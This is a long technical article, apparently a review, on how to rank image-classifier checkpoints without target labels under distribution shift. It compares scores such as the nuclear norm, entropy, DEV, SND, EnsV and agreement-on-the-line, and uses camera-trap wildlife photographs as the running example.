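| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| COT | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| Nuclear norm score | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |

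The nuclear norm score was the best on average and the most consistent. Its lowest correlation on any of the 13 test sets was 0.727, compared with 0.023 for entropy and 0.049 for confidence. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on the ImageNet group, with a correlation of 0.994 on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs most resemble the source data. ATC is therefore a strong choice for someone who has labelled source data and expects a mild shift.

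These results deserve some caution because Deng and colleagues were testing a score they had introduced, the nuclear norm. They also report Spearman correlations and weighted tau, but not the accuracy lost by using the top-ranked model. In their table, four of the confidence scores have the same correlations to three decimal places on CIFAR-10.1 as on CIFAR-10.2. Two different test sets are unlikely to match that closely four times, so this is probably a copying error. It can't explain the nuclear norm's lead, though, which comes mostly from other test sets.

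### Why entropy works for one model but not for many

Entropy predicted accuracy much better when Deng and colleagues tested one model on many datasets. Its average R-squared was 0.851, so it explained about 85 per cent of the variation in accuracy. R-squared and Spearman correlation aren't directly comparable, but the 2023 paper gives Spearman correlations for the same kind of test. For entropy, these averaged 0.968 on ImageNet, 0.988 on CIFAR-10 and 0.885 on bird species, compared with 0.580 for ranking models.

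Part of the difference comes from the test sets, most of which are copies of the same images with varying amounts of damage. Stronger damage lowers both confidence and accuracy. Calibration is also a problem, but only when comparing different models. As Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *What Does Softmax Probability Tell Us about Classifiers Ranking Across Diverse Test Conditions?*, a perfectly calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy. In real models the two differ, and the gap varies from model to model. If a model's confidence is always ten points below its accuracy, it still ranks datasets correctly, but the model can rank below a less accurate one that is well calibrated.

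Average confidence can rank a less accurate network first, as figures from *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) illustrate. On ordinary ImageNet images, a ConvNeXt network was right 86.2 per cent of the time and a Vision Transformer 81.8 per cent. Their calibration errors, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping predictions by confidence, were 0.094 and 0.038 respectively. ConvNeXt was underconfident, and if this was true at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 77 per cent. The Vision Transformer's must have been at least 78 per cent, because average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error.

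A more basic problem with energy is that two checkpoints could make identical predictions and get very different scores. The deer photograph with raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 has an energy of 2.41. Adding 10 to all three raises the energy to 12.41 but leaves every probability the same. Tu and colleagues found no obvious correlation with accuracy when they computed their own score, SoftmaxCorr, from raw numbers. They suggest this is because the ranges differ so much between models. Anyone reproducing the energy results should also check the sign, because Deng and colleagues print the formula with a minus in front but expect the score to rise with accuracy.

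The obvious remedy is to calibrate every checkpoint first. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's raw output scores by one constant, fitted on labelled source images. On ordinary ImageNet images, it reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. It can also help on new data. In Garg and colleagues' tests on natural ImageNet shifts, it cut the average error of confidence-based accuracy estimates from 18.1 points to 6.0.

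But the constant is fitted to the source images and may not suit the new ones. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling worsened the EVA network's calibration at the two highest strengths of image damage, by 0.018 and 0.034. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a geospatial model on images with added cloud and found that scaling barely changed its calibration error, from 0.400 to 0.403. Temperature scaling also requires source labels, which the ecologist may not have.

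The nuclear norm score doesn't remove the calibration problem. Suppose a checkpoint uses all its classes equally, gives its top class the same probability c on every photograph, and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The singular values then give a score of exactly c, the average confidence, so underconfidence would lower this score just as much as it lowers average confidence. Real predictions are less regular, and on ImageNet-V2 the nuclear norm score had a correlation of 0.939, while confidence had 0.709. The score must also depend on something else in the probabilities, but neither of Deng and colleagues' papers isolates it.

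Even for a single model, confidence isn't always reliable. In the 2025 paper, entropy's R-squared for ConvNeXt on the damaged ImageNet images was only 0.355, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm score. The 2023 paper reports the same nuclear norm result for the same architecture and benchmark, but 0.866 for entropy. It is unclear why only the entropy figure differs.

### Noise, tumours and a forest full of deer

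Confidence fails most clearly as a predictor of accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with heavy noise. Across the 65 networks, the correlation with accuracy was 0.023 for entropy and 0.220 for ATC, but 0.939 for the nuclear norm score and 0.959 for CTD, which only counts how many images the network puts in each class. So nearly all the useful information here was in how the predictions were spread across the classes. The ten classes are equally common, so if a network labels half of the noisy images as frogs, most of those labels must be wrong, however confident it is.

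On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, entropy had a correlation of 0.167 and the nuclear norm score 0.772. Tu and colleagues suspect that the models rely on misleading features, such as details that happened to accompany tumours in the training slides. Such models can perform equally well on the source data but very differently on new slides. A model that relies on such a detail can be confident about all its mistakes. Looking at the spread of its predictions helps if most of the new slides contain the detail, because the model then gives most of them the same answer.

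The exact correlations for Camelyon17 are uncertain. Deng and colleagues give ATC a correlation of 0.111, while Tu and colleagues give −0.111. Both papers report 0.192 for average confidence, so they probably tested the same models and one paper has the wrong sign for ATC. If the negative figure is correct, ATC's overall mean falls from 0.760 to 0.736. SoftmaxCorr's correlation also changed between the papers, from 0.420 to 0.630. None of this directly affects the nuclear norm result, but I would want someone else to repeat it before relying on the 0.772 figure.

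Dispersity also has a weakness, because real classes are often unequal in size. When every prediction is certain, the nuclear norm score depends only on the share of photographs assigned to each class. It equals the sum of the square roots of those shares, divided by √k. Suppose 90 per cent of the ecologist's animals are deer and 10 per cent are foxes.

| Checkpoint, always certain | Accuracy | Nuclear norm score |
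|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 0.89 |
| Calls everything a deer | 90% | 0.71 |
| Calls half deer and half foxes | at most 60% | 1 |

The least accurate checkpoint ranks first in the example, which shows that the nuclear norm favours equal class proportions. Deng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the score makes no assumption about these proportions. They were more accurate in 2023, when they wrote that it implicitly assumes the classes aren't strongly imbalanced.

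They also measured the effect by making some classes rarer in the damaged ImageNet images and predicting the accuracy of one Vision Transformer. The nuclear norm score became unreliable when the rarest class had less than 40 per cent as many images as the most common one, and the numbers of different animal species in a forest can easily be more unequal than that. Average confidence and DoC remained reliable throughout.

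The test set most like the ecologist's is iWildCam, where plain confidence had a correlation of 0.912 with macro-F1, compared with 0.876 for the nuclear norm score. Class entropy (−0.415) and information maximisation (−0.190) had negative correlations, so higher scores tended to go with worse models. Ordinary accuracy gives more weight to common animals than macro-F1 does, so scores that reward an even spread of predictions across classes might be even worse at predicting it.

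One way to address this problem is to compare the predictions with the real class proportions instead of equal ones. SoftmaxCorr does this with proportions estimated by a large vision-language model. On ObjectNet, whose classes are unequal in size, Tu and colleagues found that using the true proportions improved the score further. But SoftmaxCorr reached only 0.619 on iWildCam, perhaps because a general model is poor at estimating the proportions of 182 classes in camera-trap photographs. The ecologist might do better with proportions from an earlier survey of the same forest.

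Another reply is to adjust the confidence for each class separately, because class imbalance distorts confidence more for some classes than for others. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a tool called MOVAL and reports good estimates of accuracy and several other measures. MOVAL is designed to estimate a model's performance, though, and good estimates for individual models don't guarantee a good ranking when the candidates perform similarly.

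The last failure, confident collapse, is the one the nuclear norm score handles best, at least when the classes are roughly equal in size. Checkpoint A in the first example failed this way. The score can still be misleading for a checkpoint that has already trained on the unlabelled target images. Some adaptation methods train a model to make confident and varied predictions, and researchers used both information maximisation and the nuclear norm this way before using them as scores. A checkpoint trained to raise its nuclear norm will score high whether or not its answers are right. If the ecologist's pool includes such checkpoints, she shouldn't compare them with the others on this score.

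Scores based only on a model's predictions can't detect errors when those predictions are confident and evenly spread across classes. A checkpoint that labels every fox a badger and every badger a fox can get a perfect nuclear norm score with zero accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that distribution shift amplifies a model's biases, so its outputs alone are a weak guide to its accuracy. They add the predictions of a second, more general model as a reference.

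### Why no score can come with a guarantee

Garg and colleagues proved that this limit applies to every method. Their Proposition 1 covers the case where you know everything about the labelled source data and everything about the target images except their labels. Without further assumptions, you can then determine a classifier's target accuracy only if this knowledge leaves exactly one possibility for how the target labels depend on the images.

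The proof starts with two different ways of labelling the target images that both fit what you know. Suppose that, wherever the two disagree, a classifier picks the answer that is less likely under the first labelling. It then makes more errors under the first labelling than under the second. But the source data, the target images and the classifier's predictions are the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate for both, and that estimate is wrong in at least one of them.

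This doesn't require strange labels. Suppose a checkpoint calls every animal that looks large a deer and every animal that looks small a fox. Half the animals in its source data are deer, and 90 per cent of the deer but only 40 per cent of the foxes look large. The checkpoint therefore correctly labels 90 per cent of the deer and 60 per cent of the foxes, or 75 per cent of the animals overall. In the ecologist's photographs, 80 per cent of the animals look large.

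Two explanations fit her unlabelled photographs exactly. Her forest may have more deer. If deer and foxes look the same as before, 80 per cent of her animals must be deer, and the checkpoint's accuracy is 84 per cent. Or the link from appearance to species could be unchanged, so that, as in the source data, a large animal is a deer 69 per cent of the time and a small one is a fox 86 per cent of the time. The accuracy is then 73 per cent.

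Researchers call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift. Under either assumption, we can calculate the accuracy if the source data cover the kinds of images in the target. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method based on one assumption gives the wrong answer under the other. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that performance estimation still commonly assumes covariate shift, which makes it unreliable when the relationship between images and labels changes.

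The proposition is about accuracy, but ranking has the same problem. Any difference in accuracy between two checkpoints comes from the photographs on which they disagree. Without some assumption about the true labels, either checkpoint could be right about all of those photographs.

The scores often work, as the correlations above show, but the theorem means that their success depends on the kind of shift. Garg and colleagues tested ATC on 17 broad classes of living things. Its estimates missed the true accuracy by an average of 4.2 points when the new images showed the same subgroups as the training images, and by 11.4 points when they showed subgroups that the model had never seen, such as a new breed within a familiar class. A checkpoint that learned "deer" from one continent's species would face the second kind of shift on another continent.

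### ETran and fine-tuned accuracy

To sort her animals by age, the ecologist needs a score that predicts fine-tuned accuracy. *ETran* is designed for this and adds up to three scores:

- The energy score needs no class labels. It applies the energy formula to the features instead of the raw class numbers, so it also works for checkpoints without a classifying layer.
- The classification score needs them. It finds the directions in feature space that best separate the true classes, then measures how much probability a simple classifier gives to the right one.
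- The regression score is only for object detection, and needs the boxes that people have drawn around the objects.

The argument for the energy score is that a high value indicates images like those the network trained on, which it should adapt to more easily. The ETran paper tested this on 11 ImageNet networks and 11 target datasets. The energy score alone had an average weighted tau of 0.475 with fine-tuned accuracy, close to the label-based scores LogME (0.482) and SFDA (0.502) and better than LEEP (0.390). ETran's classification score alone had 0.470, and the two together had 0.562.

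The energy score performed well for a score that uses no labels. It was also positive on every target, with a minimum of 0.277, while the combined score was slightly negative on Aircraft. Computing the energy score took about five seconds per dataset, compared with 65 for LogME.

The result depended on the choice of features, and the average fell to −0.088 with raw class numbers. The paper suggests that these numbers are too specific to the source classes, especially when the source and target have very different numbers of classes. But all 11 networks had the same source classes, so differences in the scale of their raw numbers may matter just as much, as they seem to in Deng and colleagues' results.

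The energy score, as the paper defines it for object detection, isn't really label-free, because it uses features taken from inside the ground-truth bounding boxes. It ranked the best of 19 detectors first on 8 of 28 target tasks after full fine-tuning, but on none when only the detection layers were retrained.

The theory behind the score has a gap as well. The paper shows that the logarithm of an image's probability under a network equals its energy score minus a constant, so a higher score means a more probable image. But each network has its own constant, and the paper drops it when comparing networks. The argument therefore supports using the score to rank images within one network, but doesn't establish that the score can rank networks.

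The number of features could also influence the ranking. If a network's features are never negative, which is true of most of the networks tested, the energy score can't be lower than the logarithm of the number of features. That minimum is 6.2 for a ResNet-34, with 512 features, and 7.6 for a ResNet-50, with 2,048. So the score may partly favor wider networks, which often fine-tune better anyway. Width doesn't fully determine the ranking, since on CIFAR-10 the ResNet-34 scored above a GoogLeNet with twice as many features. Subtracting the logarithm of the number of features from each score would show how much of the correlation remains.

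## The case for comparing checkpoints with one another

A checkpoint that confidently labels many foxes as badgers can still get a good score if the score is computed only from its own predictions. Comparing its labels with those of the ecologist's other nineteen checkpoints on the same photographs may reveal the problem. If different models make different mistakes, the label that most of them predict is probably right, and a checkpoint whose labels often differ from the majority's is probably less accurate.

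Suppose checkpoints A, B and C sort photographs into deer and foxes and are right 90, 80 and 70 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so A is no more likely to be wrong about a photograph when B or C is. All three are then right about 50.4 per cent of the photographs and wrong about 0.6 per cent, so when they all agree, they are right almost 99 per cent of the time. A majority vote is right slightly more often than A.

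If the checkpoints' errors are independent, one can calculate their accuracies without labels. Let b be twice a checkpoint's accuracy minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For any two checkpoints, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their b's. A and B agree on 74 per cent of the photographs, A and C on 66 and B and C on 62, so the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's b, 0.64, so A's b is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90 per cent. Methods of this kind, which *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) briefly reviews, must also assume that the models beat chance, because three models that were wrong as often as these are right would agree at the same rates.

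Now suppose the accuracies stay the same, but C is wrong about every photograph that B gets wrong, and about another 10 per cent. A's errors are still independent of theirs.

| | A | B | C | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, independent errors | 90% | 80% | 70% | 90.2% |
| Agreement with the vote, independent errors | 89% | 85% | 77% | |
| Accuracy, B and C share errors | 90% | 80% | 70% | 79% |
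| Agreement with the vote, B and C share errors | 75% | 99% | 91% | |

Agreement with the vote ranks the checkpoints correctly if their errors are independent. If B and C share errors, they outvote A, and A ranks last even though it is the best checkpoint. The calculation from the previous paragraph then gives accuracies of 72 per cent for A and 105 per cent for B. A figure above 100 per cent is clearly wrong, but a smaller overlap in errors would produce wrong accuracies that look plausible.

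### Choosing among adapted checkpoints

Much of the research on this idea comes from unsupervised domain adaptation, which trains a network on both labelled source images and unlabelled target images. A second loss typically pulls the features of the two sets closer together. If this loss has too little weight, the network barely adapts, but if it has too much, the features of target foxes may end up among those of source deer. People therefore train many versions with different settings and save checkpoints along the way. They then need to pick one without target labels, using a score called a validator, which is meant to predict direct accuracy.

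The simplest validator is accuracy on held-out source images. Others are entropy, information maximisation and the nuclear norm, called BNM here. ClassAMI groups the features with k-means and measures how well the groups match the predicted classes.

You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed deep embedded validation (DEV), which gives more weight to the source images that look like target images:

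1. Hold back some of the labelled source images.
2. Run the checkpoint on the other source images and on the target images, and train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart by their features.
3. Weight each held-back image by the classifier's probability that it is a target image, divided by the probability that it is a source image. Adjust for the sizes of the two sets.
4. Multiply each held-back image's loss by its weight and take the average.
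5. Correct this average for chance variation in the weights. The checkpoint with the lowest result wins.

Suppose 80 per cent of the source photographs were taken by day and 20 per cent at night, and the ecologist's photographs have the opposite mix. Daytime photographs get a weight of 0.25 and night photographs a weight of 4. A checkpoint that errs on 5 per cent of daytime photographs and 30 per cent of night photographs has a source error of 10 per cent. Its weighted error is 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 × 30, or 25 per cent, which is also its error on her photographs.

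The correction in step 5 relies on the weights having an expected average of 1. If they average more than 1, and higher weights go with higher weighted losses, the estimate is probably too high. DEV adds η × (average weight − 1) to the estimate, where η is minus the covariance of the weighted losses and the weights, divided by the variance of the weights.

Kaichao You and colleagues tested DEV on VisDA, where a network has to adapt from computer-rendered images to real photographs. They trained one adaptation algorithm with 25 combinations of settings. The model DEV chose was 72.4 per cent accurate, 0.1 points below the best. Choosing without the correction gave 70.2 per cent, and choosing by source error gave 66.4 per cent.

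DEV assumes that images with the same features are equally likely to be deer in both domains. Adaptation can break this assumption by giving target foxes features like those of source deer. The small classifier then can't separate the foxes from the deer, so the source deer keep ordinary weights. Because the checkpoint labels the source deer correctly, DEV's error estimate is low even though the checkpoint misclassifies all of those foxes.

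*Tune it the Right Way* (Saito, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced soft neighbourhood density (SND), which uses only the target images. For each image, SND measures how similar the checkpoint's probabilities are to those for every other image. It divides these similarities by 0.05, so that the closest matches get nearly all the weight, and then turns them into shares with a softmax. The score is the average entropy of these shares, and a higher value means images have many close neighbours.

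If each of the ecologist's photographs has 500 near-identical neighbours and nothing else close by, SND is log 500, or 6.2. If adaptation wrongly splits every such group in half, SND falls to about 5.5. Saito and colleagues give a toy example of such a split, where the target contains only one of the two source classes. The badly adapted network spreads the target over both classes with high confidence, so it scores better on entropy, but the network that keeps the neighbours together scores better on SND.

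SND reaches its maximum, 9.2 for ten thousand photographs, when a checkpoint gives them all the same answer. Saito and colleagues advise checking that the network still does well on its source training data. This would catch a network that gives the same answer for all images, but not one that does so only on the target data.

### A million checkpoints

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, ran what they believed was the largest comparison at the time. They trained ten algorithms on 31 transfers, with 100 random settings for each pairing of algorithm and transfer, and saved 20 checkpoints per run. Most transfers used two choices of feature layer, which brought the total to a million checkpoints.

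They evaluated each validator with a weighted Spearman correlation, which gives more weight to checkpoints with a high score or a high accuracy. For the best version of each validator, the table shows this correlation, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the 18 transfers between sets of photographs and drawings of everyday objects.

| Validator | Correlation with target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 86.7 |
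| DEVN (DEV with rescaled weights) | 81.2 |
| ClassAMI | 75.9 |
| BNM | 60.6 |
| Entropy | 47.0 |
| DEV | 30.1 |
| SND | −74.6 |

DEV did poorly partly because its correction can become enormous when the weights hardly vary. DEVN prevents this. Musgrave and colleagues also print the formula for η without its minus sign. This may only be a misprint, but if their code had the same error, the correction would have added noise instead of removing it.

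SND's correlations were negative on all 18 transfers. Random settings produce many failed training runs, so the pool probably contained many collapsed checkpoints, which SND ranks highest. Saito and colleagues chose among a few reasonable settings, where collapse should be rarer.

Source accuracy did badly on a larger set of 12 transfers between photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art. It ranked most checkpoints correctly but put the unadapted network first. Adapting from clip art to photographs with DANN, a popular algorithm, could have raised accuracy from 44.1 to 53.8 per cent, but choosing by source accuracy brought no improvement. Even the best validator for each algorithm lost an average of between 1.7 and 6.3 points compared with an oracle.

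All of these checkpoints shared the ResNet-50 architecture, except in one small digit task. In *Selecting which Dense Retriever to use for Zero-Shot Search*, Khramtsova, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) note that a shared architecture makes selection much simpler. They adapted label-free methods from vision to a mixed pool of text-search models and found those methods ineffective for choosing a good model.

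### Letting the checkpoints vote

The validators above score each checkpoint separately. EnsV, introduced by Hu, Luo and colleagues in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, instead averages the predictions of all candidates and chooses the checkpoint whose answers match the average most often. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) starts from a similar consensus before collecting any labels.

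Hu and colleagues counted how often each method chose the very worst candidate. In 131 standard adaptation tasks, entropy did so 15 times, SND 33 times, Corr-C (a score based on correlations between classes) 80 times, and EnsV never. Most tasks had about seven candidates, so choosing at random would have picked the worst about 19 times. On Office-Home, a set of images of everyday objects, EnsV's choices averaged 70.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 70.7 for the best candidates and 60.3 for the worst.

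Hu and colleagues prove that the averaged prediction has a lower log loss than the worst candidate. They call EnsV "certified" to avoid that candidate, but the proof doesn't cover the candidate closest to the average, which is the one EnsV selects. If two of three checkpoints confidently make the same mistakes on 30 per cent of the photographs, they determine the average, and EnsV chooses one of them even if the third is right 90 per cent of the time.

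*Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* tries to improve the vote by selecting the voters first:

1. Train several adaptation algorithms with several settings each, and save checkpoints during training.
2. Within each algorithm, find the checkpoint that each of 13 validators ranks first.
3. For each target image, average the probabilities from all these nominated checkpoints. A checkpoint with three nominations counts three times.
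4. Take the class with the highest average as the reference answer.
5. Score every saved checkpoint by how often it matches the reference within each class, averaged over the classes, and keep the one with the highest score.

The study used seven transfers between medical datasets, five for recognising Alzheimer's disease in brain scans and two for recognising pneumonia in chest X-rays. Each transfer used nine of the ten algorithms, because one was only for brain scans and another only for X-rays. With 150 checkpoints per algorithm, there were 1,350 candidate checkpoints for each transfer. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

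| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 90.8% |
| Two-level vote | 84.5% |
| Vote of all checkpoints | 83.0% |
| Vote of nominated checkpoints, ignoring algorithms | 81.7% |
| DEVN, the best single validator | 81.5% |
| DEV | 80.9% |
| Source loss | 80.7% |

The two-level vote closed about 31 per cent of the gap between DEVN and the oracle (more than a third, according to the paper's introduction). It beat every individual validator in five of the seven transfers (six, according to the introduction).

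Half of the three-point gain over DEVN came from averaging all the checkpoints, which needs no validators. The two-level vote beat this average in six transfers, usually by one or two points. Results often varied by more than that across the five data splits, so the vote probably helps, but the size of its benefit is not well established.

Quotas for each algorithm make the voters more varied, and nominating checkpoints from the whole pool without them removed nearly all of the gain. The paper suggests that without quotas, a validator favours algorithms whose training objective is similar to its own score. BNM, for example, is both an algorithm and a validator, so it may nominate checkpoints that were trained to raise its score.

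All seven tasks had only two classes, so any two checkpoints that were wrong about an image gave the same wrong answer. With more classes, independent mistakes would often differ, so the right answer could win with fewer votes. The paper leaves testing with more classes to future work.

The method is also slow. Training one algorithm at one setting took 6 to 15 hours for brain scans, so the 27 runs for a single split would take at least 160 hours. Someone who has trained that many models could also keep them all and combine them. *Parameter Choice and Neuro-Symbolic Approaches for Deep Domain-Invariant Learning* (2024) combines the adapted models using learned weights, and reports higher accuracy than any single model in its pool. This wouldn't help the ecologist, who can run only one model.

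### Agreement on the line

Agreement can also show whether accuracy on source images reliably predicts accuracy on target images. For many kinds of shift, models lie close to a straight line when their target accuracy is plotted against their source accuracy. The line is straightest after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens with neural networks, the agreement between pairs of networks on target images, plotted against their agreement on source images, follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so anyone with several networks can fit the line and use it to estimate target accuracy from source accuracy.

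On ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 80 per cent source accuracy, it predicts 70.7 per cent accuracy on the new photographs, while the line through the true accuracies predicts 68.7 per cent.

Any rising line leaves the models in the same order as source accuracy, so this simple version can't improve the ranking. It is still useful as a check, because the ecologist can choose by source accuracy if the pairs lie close to a line but not if they scatter widely. A second version, ALine-D, also uses how often each model agrees with the others and can change the order.

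The line was nearly perfect on six of the eight datasets in the main test, but not on the two that most resemble difficult real use. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, source accuracy explained only 26 per cent of the variation in target accuracy, and source agreement explained 23 per cent of the variation in target agreement. On the camera-trap photographs of iWildCam, the figures were 74 per cent for accuracy and 42 per cent for agreement. The check would therefore have correctly shown that the line was unreliable on both datasets.

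ALine-D's estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on datasets with a strong line, and by about 5 points on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, which lack one. Baek and colleagues write that it still beats earlier methods on such datasets. Their figures support this for Camelyon17 but not for iWildCam, where ALine-D was off by 4.95 points and plain average confidence by 4.46.

Both versions need labelled source images, and the main tests compared networks trained on the same source data. The matching slopes also seem specific to neural networks. On foggy images, accuracy and agreement followed different lines for random forests and other older methods.

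### A labelled stand-in for the target

Sun, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Models in Unlabeled New Environments*, avoid voting by testing all the models on another dataset that resembles the target and has real labels. They ranked 280 models, all trained on the same dataset, at recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras. The table shows how well the ranking on each labelled dataset matched the true ranking on the target.

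| Dataset used for ranking | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Held-out source images | 0.320 |
| CUHK03 | 0.529 |
| Market-1501 | 0.778 |
| PersonX (computer-generated) | 0.816 |

The model that did best on the source images was 5.5 points worse on the target than the best available model. Sun and colleagues suspect that many models had overfitted the source dataset, which is smaller than ImageNet.

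They also found that rankings were better when a dataset's image features were more like the target's, so they built a closer match to the target from several datasets. They grouped the people in a large labelled pool by appearance, measured how far each group was from the target, and drew more people from the closer groups.

This works well for recognising people because the stand-in dataset can show different people from the target. For ordinary classification it must contain the same classes as the target, and Sun and colleagues note that few such datasets exist. The ecologist may have one if another team has published labelled camera-trap photographs of the same species from a similar forest. She would also need to check that none of her twenty checkpoints was trained on those photographs.

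### When checkpoints share their mistakes

Real checkpoints rarely make errors independently, because many were trained on the same photographs and some photographs are hard for most models. Baek and colleagues cite a theoretical account that assumes a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong.

In the extreme case, checkpoint A misclassifies 10 of 100 photographs, B misclassifies those 10 and 10 more, and C misclassifies those 20 and another 10. The majority vote then always matches B's answer. A and C each agree with the vote on 90 photographs, so the score ranks B first and ties A, the best checkpoint, with C, the worst. In any larger pool with this pattern and an odd number of checkpoints, the vote matches the checkpoint with the median accuracy.

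This may partly explain why EnsV is better at avoiding the worst candidate than at finding the best. Hu and colleagues tested it on a pool that began with the best of 28 models, then added the others from better to worse. Its choice stayed above the median throughout, but they warn that it can fail when most of the pool is poor or when the candidates are too similar in accuracy to separate.

One reply is to count families of checkpoints instead of individual ones, as the medical study does with its quotas. If twelve of the ecologist's twenty checkpoints are variants of one network, she could give that family a single vote. Adding checkpoints trained on different photographs would help more, because different architectures can still learn the same misleading detail from the same data.

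Another option is to measure how much the networks' mistakes overlap on labelled source images. The agreement line does this indirectly, because mistakes that two networks share raise their agreement on the source as well as on the target. It doesn't require independent errors, but it assumes that the relation between agreement and accuracy carries over to the new data.

The proof by Garg and colleagues implies that no one can verify such an assumption from the unlabelled photographs alone. In the first example with shared mistakes, the three checkpoints' predictions would be unchanged if the majority were right about every photograph. B would then be 99 per cent accurate and A only 75 per cent, so ranking B first would be correct.

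## Do the scores beat a fixed ranking, and do their results hold across datasets?

The ecologist could ignore her photographs and download the largest checkpoint on her list. Sceptics claim that this would work better than the scores in the usual tests, because the same few large networks are the most accurate on almost every dataset. A score that happens to favour large networks would then appear to pick the right checkpoint for each dataset. Sceptics also claim that any remaining success depends so much on the dataset, the pool of checkpoints and the measure of accuracy that nobody can rely on the scores for a new problem.

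Most of the evidence concerns label-based scores, and three of them appear in nearly every comparison. H-score measures how much of the variation in a checkpoint's features lies between classes, discounting redundant features. LogME models the labels as a linear function of the features plus noise and computes the probability of the true labels, averaged over the possible linear functions. SFDA projects the features onto the directions that best separate the classes, gives extra weight to examples that are hard to classify, and adds up the log-probabilities of the true labels.

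### One order for every dataset

The most common benchmark has 11 networks, all trained on ImageNet: four ResNets, three DenseNets, GoogLeNet, Inception v3, and two small networks designed for phones, MobileNet and MNASNet. Singh and colleagues ranked them in one fixed order, starting with ResNet-152, DenseNet-201 and ResNet-101, and used that order for every dataset. The table compares the fixed ranking's weighted tau with that of six label-based scores. TransRate estimates how much information the features carry about the labels, and GBC measures how little the classes overlap in feature space.

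| Dataset | Fixed order | LogME | N-LEEP | H-score | SFDA | TransRate | GBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 0.84 | 0.41 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Textures | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Food | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.30 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
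| Pets | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.448 | 0.195 | 0.007 |

The fixed order did best on five datasets and tied with H-score on CIFAR-10. It works because the results barely change from one dataset to the next. ResNet-152 was the most accurate network on eight of the benchmark's ten datasets, and the second most accurate network was always one of the top three in the fixed order.

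Singh and colleagues point to similar patterns in other benchmarks. In a comparison of object detectors, one network won 4 of the 5 tasks, and in a comparison of vision transformers, the larger of two versions came first on 8 of 11. Singh and colleagues didn't test NCE, LEEP or PARC, so the table gives no direct evidence about those scores.

### Was the order chosen with the results in view?

Singh and colleagues describe their order as a simple heuristic based on size, with ResNets and DenseNets alternating. But size alone doesn't produce this order. They place DenseNet-201, which has about 20 million weights, above ResNet-101, which has about 45 million, and GoogLeNet above its much larger successor, Inception v3. They present the networks' actual rankings before introducing the order and don't explain why the two families should alternate, so the results probably influenced their choice.

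No single order could average 0.91, however carefully someone chose it, if the best network really varied from dataset to dataset. The result is therefore good evidence that the benchmark hardly tests whether a score can match networks to datasets. It's weaker evidence that a user could have beaten the scores without looking at any data, because that user would have had to fix the order in advance.

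Two such orders, by number of weights and by ImageNet accuracy, were available from published figures. If the true ranking were exactly the fixed order, the first would get a weighted tau of about 0.6 and the second about 0.7. The real rankings differ a little from the fixed order, so the true values could be somewhat lower or higher. A fixed rule chosen in advance would then probably do about as well as LogME or slightly better, with a much smaller lead than the one in the table.

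A fairer test would build the order from all datasets except one and apply it to the one left out. The order would probably still do very well for these 11 networks, since their ranks are so stable. But it doesn't cover a twelfth network from a new family, so a user would need some general rule to place that network.

### Taking out the largest networks

Singh and colleagues also removed four large networks (ResNet-152, ResNet-101, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-201) one at a time. Most scores fell sharply, and with seven networks left, every score was below 0.6 on all datasets except Textures and Pets. Each score dropped steeply on at least one dataset after a single network was removed.

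They conclude that the scores had mostly been detecting the largest networks. The drop fits this explanation, but removing the best candidates also makes the remaining ones harder to rank by any method, because their accuracies are closer together. The paper doesn't report how the fixed order does on the same seven networks. If it had stayed near 0.9, the scores would look bad, but if it had also dropped, the smaller pool would just be a harder test. The paper describes the final pool as having one network per family, but it includes both ResNet-34 and ResNet-50.

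Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues (2025), in *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability*, used a pool closer to what the sceptics ask for. It has 11 ImageNet networks, including four vision transformers, and mostly one size of each design, though it includes both a ResNet-50 and a version with wider layers. They fine-tuned each network on 12 target datasets, five of which are also in the table above: Aircraft, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Textures and Pets.

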